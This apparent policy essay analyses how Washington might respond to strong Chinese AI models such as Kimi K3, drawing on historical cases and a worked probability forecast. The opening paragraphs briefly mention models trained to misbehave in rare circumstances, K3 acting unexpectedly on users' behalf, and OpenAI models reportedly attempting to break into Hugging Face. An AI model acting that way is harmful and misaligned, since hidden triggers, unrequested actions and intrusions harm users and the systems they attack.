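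A local copy has other risks. Its developer could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, and no test can cover every circumstance. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. The chairmen's point about dependence also applies, because a power company that builds its software around one model cannot replace it quickly. These risks are good reasons for strict rules in sensitive places and for independent tests before anyone uses a model there.

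A ban would do little to stop hacking, because criminals could ignore it and people in other countries could still download the weights. The British institute says that the months between a closed model and its open equivalent give defenders time to prepare, and no American rule on who may use K3 would lengthen that time. Defenders also use open models. The Decoder reported that in the week of the joint test, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to help fend them off.

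Restricting use is also an indirect response to distillation. American AI developers can act more directly by closing fraudulent accounts, slowing down users who collect answers in bulk and hiding more of their models' reasoning. A ban might reduce what Moonshot earns from copying, if it did copy, but it would also hurt American companies that use its model and copied nothing.

The main argument against a ban is the cost to American users. One developer quoted by Taboga estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. But K3 saved only 29 percent compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and was half as fast. The savings come mostly from cheaper Chinese models, which a general ban would also cover. Chinese competition probably also pushes American prices down. The companies behind the July letter had their own reasons to make these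 points. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

Taboga proposes distinguishing online services from local copies, and sensitive work from ordinary business. This is more sensible than a general ban, judging by the evidence from 2026. It would keep Moonshot's service out of government offices and banks while letting a start-up run K3 on its own servers. It would also require officials to decide which uses are sensitive and to test each new model as it comes out. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3, so those tests would have to be quick.

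## Forecasting the policy response to the next AI surprise

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months after K3, so officials will probably face another surprising Chinese model soon. Nobody can say what that model will be able to do, but the policy response is somewhat easier to forecast, because earlier governments left laws, orders and budgets that forecasters can date and count.

### Policy windows and focusing events

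Maricopa's *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* recounts how the political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window while studying American health care and transportation in the 1970s and 1980s. He noticed that problems, proposals and political moods change largely independently. People start to worry about a problem, specialists refine ideas they have often held for years, and an election or a scandal changes what politicians want. A window opens when all three line up.

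Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that someone has to prepare a solution in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design one. They add that most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone uses them. A forecaster should therefore look for policy proposals that already exist and not expect every AI surprise to produce a law.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining laws than at predicting them. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, call it a "universal theory", and its breadth is a problem for forecasters. A historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood behind any law that has passed, but predicting when the three will coincide is much harder.

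Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examines how sudden disasters, which he calls focusing events, change what governments work on. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Even with years of earlier bills to draw on, Congress still took about seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 did little visible damage and happened in an already polarized field, and Birkland finds that its results were less concrete.

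A strong foreign AI model resembles Three Mile Island more than an oil spill, because people argue about harm that has not happened yet. Birkland (2019) also questions whether an event with a clear time and place has a clear cause or remedy. People who agreed that K3 was alarming, for example, could still disagree about what to do, because the remedy depends on how Moonshot built it. If Moonshot copied American models, the remedy is to stop distillation, and if it used forbidden chips, the remedy is stricter export controls. Neither will help much if it simply had good engineers.

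### Who gains from the alarm

Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. The usual theory is that people do this when they gain from a strong response and control the information others need to check their claims. Chaim Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) argues this about the claims made before the Iraq War. The Air Force's high missile estimates and DARPA's use of Japan to win money for computing also fit the theory.

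People who stand to gain from a policy can still be right about the threat, though. American chipmakers wanted protection from Japan and were right that they were losing the memory market. People can also gain by making a threat look small. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that a ban could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, but Nvidia and companies that save money by using Chinese models gain from keeping them legal. A forecaster should ask which side is better organized. In the 1980s the chipmakers organized years before their customers did and got price floors. In July 2026 the technology companies that opposed restrictions published their letter eight days after K3's release.

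### Whether investors overreact

De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, tested whether investors push prices too far in response to news. They repeatedly formed portfolios of the New York Stock Exchange's 35 biggest losers and 35 biggest winners of the previous three years. Over the next three years, the losers beat the market by 19.6 percent on average and the winners trailed it by about 5 percent. They concluded that investors had been too gloomy about the losers and too hopeful about the winners.

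Defenders of efficient pricing argue that prices already reflect what investors can know, so nobody can reliably profit by betting on a reversal. Eugene Fama argued in 1998 that studies had found underreaction about as often as overreaction, as one would expect from chance, and that many of the results disappeared when researchers used different methods. Shares that have lost most of their value may also be riskier, in which case their higher returns compensate investors for that risk.

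Nvidia's recovery after the DeepSeek crash seems to support De Bondt and Thaler's finding that investors overreact, but one recovery is too little evidence to be sure. They also studied three-year losses across many companies, not a one-day fall in one. Share prices seem to reflect some AI news slowly. When Borri and colleagues removed the weeks of major model releases from their data, the shares that rise most with AI use still beat those that rise least by 0.34 percent a week.

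The price movement matters to a policy forecast mainly because politicians see it. President Trump did not comment publicly on R1 until a week after its release, on the day Nvidia's stock crashed. A mistaken sell-off can create an opportunity for new policy as easily as a correct one.

### Being first and spreading widely

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that governments focus too much on which country invents a technology first. He claims that a country gains lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-made, interchangeable parts more widely. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer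 electronics, but American businesses adopted computers faster.

If Ding is right, a Chinese model's rank on a test matters less than how many Chinese companies use it productively. A ban could then hurt the United States by slowing American companies' adoption of cheap AI. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had handled more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but CNBC is an American broadcaster.

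Ding's theory is based on only three industrial revolutions. It is also about economic growth, so it may not apply to weapons, which can matter before they spread. AI may also be different if a leading laboratory can use its best model to build the next one, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of fading. The theory still helps with forecasting because it suggests that officials will keep reacting to demonstrations even when adoption matters more.

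### How long earlier responses took

In the table, a measure is binding if it created an agency, committed money, or imposed a legal duty. China's 2017 plan is a borderline case because it mostly set targets.

| Surprise | First official act | First binding measure | Delay | Earlier draft or legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation plan, October 1981 | Britain's Alvey committee, 1982 | Alvey funding, April 1983 | 18 months | In part |
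| Japanese memory chips, 1985 price collapse | US government opens its own dumping case, December 1985 | Dumping duties, by mid-1986 | About a year | Yes |
| Sputnik, October 4, 1957 | Science adviser, November 7 | ARPA, February 1958 | 4 months | No |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Approval to draft a plan, July 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | In part |
| Orbital glider, reported October 16, 2021 | General Milley's confirmation, October 27 | None clearly due to the test | | |
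| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Draft rules, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 | Over 7 months | In part |
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 (Europe) | Italy questions DeepSeek, January 28 | Italian order, January 30 | 10 days | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 (US federal) | Navy warning, January 24 | License requirement for the H20 chip, April 9 | 79 days | Yes |
| Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | White House accusation, July 22 | Remote-access rule for chips, November 16 | 123 days | Yes |

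Existing drafts and laws help, but the dumping cases show that they do not guarantee speed. Whether one official can act alone matters more. Italy's data regulator could act without a vote, as could the secretary of defense when he created ARPA. Congress took almost ten months to create NASA and eleven to pass the education act. In early February 2025, two members announced a bill against DeepSeek on government devices, according to Fortune. The bill followed the approach used against TikTok, according to National News Desk's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices, mirroring TikTok concerns* (2025). Even with that template, Congress passed only narrower bans, and not until December. One of them, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers the intelligence agencies' systems.

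The last row of the table may give K3 too much credit. The Commerce Department's November rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds license requirements for chips going to five countries (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). One of the five is Thailand, where the White House had said Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips (Stan, *White House*, 2026). But the rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The House had already passed a bill with the same aim, and the chairman of its China committee said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee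 on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A forecaster who watched only Chinese model releases would have missed the scandal that created the opportunity for the rule.

The table leaves out a faster measure that K3 almost certainly did not cause. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that on July 24, eight days after K3's release, the Department of Homeland Security signed an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. The department did not publish the order until October 20. The 2018 law behind it requires a federal council to review the evidence and make a recommendation first, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). That would have been hard to do in eight days.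 If the order is counted as a response to R1 instead, it took eighteen months.

### Surprises that drew little reaction

The table includes only events that people remember, and they remember them partly because governments or investors reacted. A forecaster who counts only famous cases will overestimate the reaction to the next surprise.

DeepSeek's V3 is the clearest example of a surprise that few people noticed. DeepSeek released it the day after Christmas 2024 and reported the training cost that would alarm investors a month later. V3 impressed specialists, but DeepSeek's phone app did not come out until January, so the public had nothing to try and no download ranking to read about.

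Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale in August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Analysts who took it apart found a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. American export controls should have made such a chip very difficult for SMIC to produce. Some members of Congress demanded an end to all sales to both companies. Raimondo said in September that she had seen no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules 49 days after the phone's release, but officials had been preparing the change for months. Apple's shares fell about 6 percent over two days in early September, mostly on reports that Chinese agencies had told staff not to use iPhones.

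The phone had less effect than R1 partly because Americans could not easily buy one. Its chip was also no threat to the best foreign products, because Taiwan's TSMC had been making 7-nanometer chips in volume since 2018. But the chip was important evidence for judging the export controls.

Kimi K2, Moonshot's open-weight model of July 2025, had a trillion parameters and did well on coding tests. A *Nature* headline quoted the phrase "another DeepSeek moment". Investors barely reacted, and within a week Nvidia announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 chip in China again. American policy thus loosened, the opposite of what one would expect if K2 had caused alarm. K2 was not a reasoning model and did not match the best American ones, and after R1 a good, cheap Chinese model was no longer much of a surprise.

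Possible explanations for the weak reactions are that V3 had no public audience, the Mate 60 Pro had no American customers, and K2 was not novel. None of them set off a market crash that would have forced politicians to comment. These explanations are easy to construct afterwards, and they fit K3 poorly, because investors sold even though it arrived long after R1. Explaining a weak reaction by the absence of a crash is also partly circular, because a crash is itself a reaction.

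Adding three quiet cases doesn't remove the bias either, because these are the quiet cases that people still remember. A better method is to set a rule in advance, such as a minimum score on an independent test, and count every model that meets it.

### A worked forecast

Forecasters need a question that people judging independently would answer the same way once the deadline passes, such as whether the United States will adopt a binding federal limit on private use of Chinese AI models within 180 days of the next comparable release.

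A Chinese model's release is comparable if, within 30 days, the model matches or beats the best public model of at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A binding limit is a final federal law, regulation or order that forbids some private use of a Chinese model in the United States or requires a license for it. Work on federal contracts does not count as private use. The limit counts from the day officials adopt it, even if it takes effect later.

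These definitions settle some likely disputes in advance. The Homeland Security order would not count because it binds government agencies. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan under which companies such as Airbnb would have to name their Chinese models on their websites. That plan would not count either, because the companies could keep using the models. A forecaster who counted disclosure rules should give a higher estimate.

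The next step is to count past cases. Neither R1 nor K3 has led to such a limit, although K3's 180 days do not end until January 12, 2027. Treating K3 as a provisional "no" gives no successes in two cases. Nobody should conclude from this that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule is a simple way to avoid that mistake:

estimated chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of cases and s is the number in which the event happened. The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the event happened in neither of two cases, the formula gives 1/4, or 25 percent. V3 and K2 do not clearly meet the definition above, but including them reduces the bias toward famous cases. The last row of the table below is hypothetical. It shows the estimate if a full search found ten qualifying releases, none of them followed by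 a limit.

| Cases counted | Successes | Laplace estimate | 90 percent range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and K3 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2% to 63% |
| R1, K3, V3 and K2 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1% to 45% |
| Ten releases (hypothetical) | 0 of 10 | 8% | 0.5% to 24% |

The ranges are wide but probably still too narrow, because they are based on the assumption that the cases are independent. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, and the same president was in office for nearly all of the 180-day periods.

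The middle row is a reasonable place to start. A chance of 1 in 6 equals odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Odds are convenient because a forecaster can multiply them by a number above 1 for each reason to expect a limit and by a number below 1 for each reason to doubt it.

| Reason | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| Trade truce with China and opposition from American companies | 0.5 |
| Difficulty of enforcing a ban on downloaded models | 0.8 |
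| Existing powers that officials could use quickly | 1.5 |
| New Congress in January 2027 | 1.2 |

The forecast should adjust most for the US-China truce. When the chip rule came out in November, Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Reuters reported (via AsiaOne) that officials liked the disclosure plan because it would discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or industry. The US government had used a model from China's Alibaba on a website for searching proposed regulations.

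Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can copy the weights. The factor is no lower than 0.8 because a government can adopt a rule it cannot fully enforce, and large companies would probably obey it.

Officials can already use several powers without a new law. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to American customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies for distillation, and sanctions usually forbid Americans to do business with the target. In 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It had not done so by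 mid-October 2026 (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The list mainly restricts what Americans can export to a listed company, so adding a laboratory might not stop anyone from running a model they had already downloaded.

The new Congress is only a modest reason to expect new restrictions on Chinese models. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 after a campaign in which AI was prominent, and members of both parties have sponsored bills against Chinese models. But every unpassed bill expires when the old Congress ends, the Republican chairmen who investigated Chinese models lose their committees, and Trump can veto any new bill. The annual defense bill is the most likely law to include a restriction. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) lists AI among the bill's main subjects, and *Important Asia Provisions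 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee. Earlier defense acts restricted DeepSeek only on government systems.

Multiplying 0.2 by all four factors gives odds of 0.144, which is a chance of about 13 percent.

Other forecasters could reasonably reach very different numbers. The truce and the companies' opposition already help explain why no limit followed K3, so the factor of 0.5 may count them twice. Without that factor, the forecast rises to 22 percent. Starting from the 25 percent estimate and accepting only the reasons to raise it gives 38 percent, while starting from 8 percent and accepting only the reasons to lower it gives 4 percent. If Washington adopted a limit before January 12, the four cases would include one success, and Laplace's rule would give 33 percent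 before any adjustment.

The 180-day deadline keeps the number low. Over two years the chance would be considerably higher, since Congress would have time to act.

### What forecasting platforms asked

Public forecasting questions offer a rough check. Polymarket traders bet on whether a US ban would stop most Americans from using DeepSeek's models. The version that ended on March 31, 2025 drew $547,000 in trading from 918 traders (Struct's *DeepSeek banned in US before April*), and one with a June 30 deadline drew $162,000 (Struct's *DeepSeek banned in US before July*). No such ban took effect by either date, so under the stated terms the answer to both was no. Both questions required a broader ban than the worked forecast, which needs only some private use to become illegal.

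Other traders bet on how DeepSeek's models would rank. Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28* records that the answer was no, and that market prices implied a 99.95 percent chance of that outcome just before settlement.

*Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, asked whether this would happen before 2025. The 48 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it did not happen. Less than two years after that deadline, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The forecasters were right about the date, but it would have been wrong to read their 1 percent as a prediction that Washington would never restrict access.

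The TikTok case also shows that the US government can restrict a popular Chinese product. On Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*, forecasters gave a 99 percent chance of a ban or forced sale before 2025, and the question resolved yes. Congress passed the TikTok law in April 2024, almost four years after Trump first tried to ban the app by executive order. The case therefore supports a higher long-run forecast of restrictions, but it is weak evidence about the first 180 days.

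The 99 percent and 1 percent figures are poor evidence of foresight, because forecasters can revise their answers as the deadline approaches. A researcher would need the forecasts people made in the first week after a surprise to learn how well they predict the response.

### What governments can prepare

Independent testing has become much faster. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek 253 days after R1's release, when newer models had already replaced R1. Its joint test of K3 with UK AISI took seven days, but it covered only hacking, and the testers had to use Moonshot's online service. Moonshot didn't release the weights until July 27, four days after the results came out (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

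Governments could plan for two rounds of tests, a quick one through the developer's service and a fuller one once they can run the model themselves. They would need enough chips to run a model as large as K3, test questions that developers have never seen, and an agreed way to measure the cost of finishing a task, which matters when investors are reacting to a claim about price. Quick results might have calmed investors after R1, but they could also start a panic if a model turned out to be better than its developer had claimed.

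Officials can also draft proposals before they need them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that opportunities to change policy can pass before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. A useful draft would state which test results would justify a restriction, whom it would cover, and what it would cost them. Officials who wait until the week of a release are likely to use whatever measure already exists.

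The main objection to advance drafting is that it also makes weak ideas easier to adopt. People who already want a particular measure can present it as the answer to whatever has just happened, and legislators in a hurry may not ask whether it fits. The chip industry's 1985 proposals led to price floors that mostly benefited Japanese producers. According to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), the DeepSeek order covers both the company's own services and third-party products developed using its models, and the department did not specify the security threats behind it.

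*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* makes a similar objection to a general ban. It argues that a "reflexive crackdown" would disadvantage American researchers while developers elsewhere kept using the models, and would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. The harm to American researchers is the more convincing argument because a ban would apply to them directly, while the effect on the talks is harder to predict.

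The objection is a reason to draft measures in public before anyone is alarmed, so that the people who would pay for them have time to criticize them. Computer makers had no such chance before the 1986 chip agreement. Restrictions should also expire unless officials can show that they still work. The chip agreement ran for only five years, which gave computer makers a chance to get its price floors dropped.
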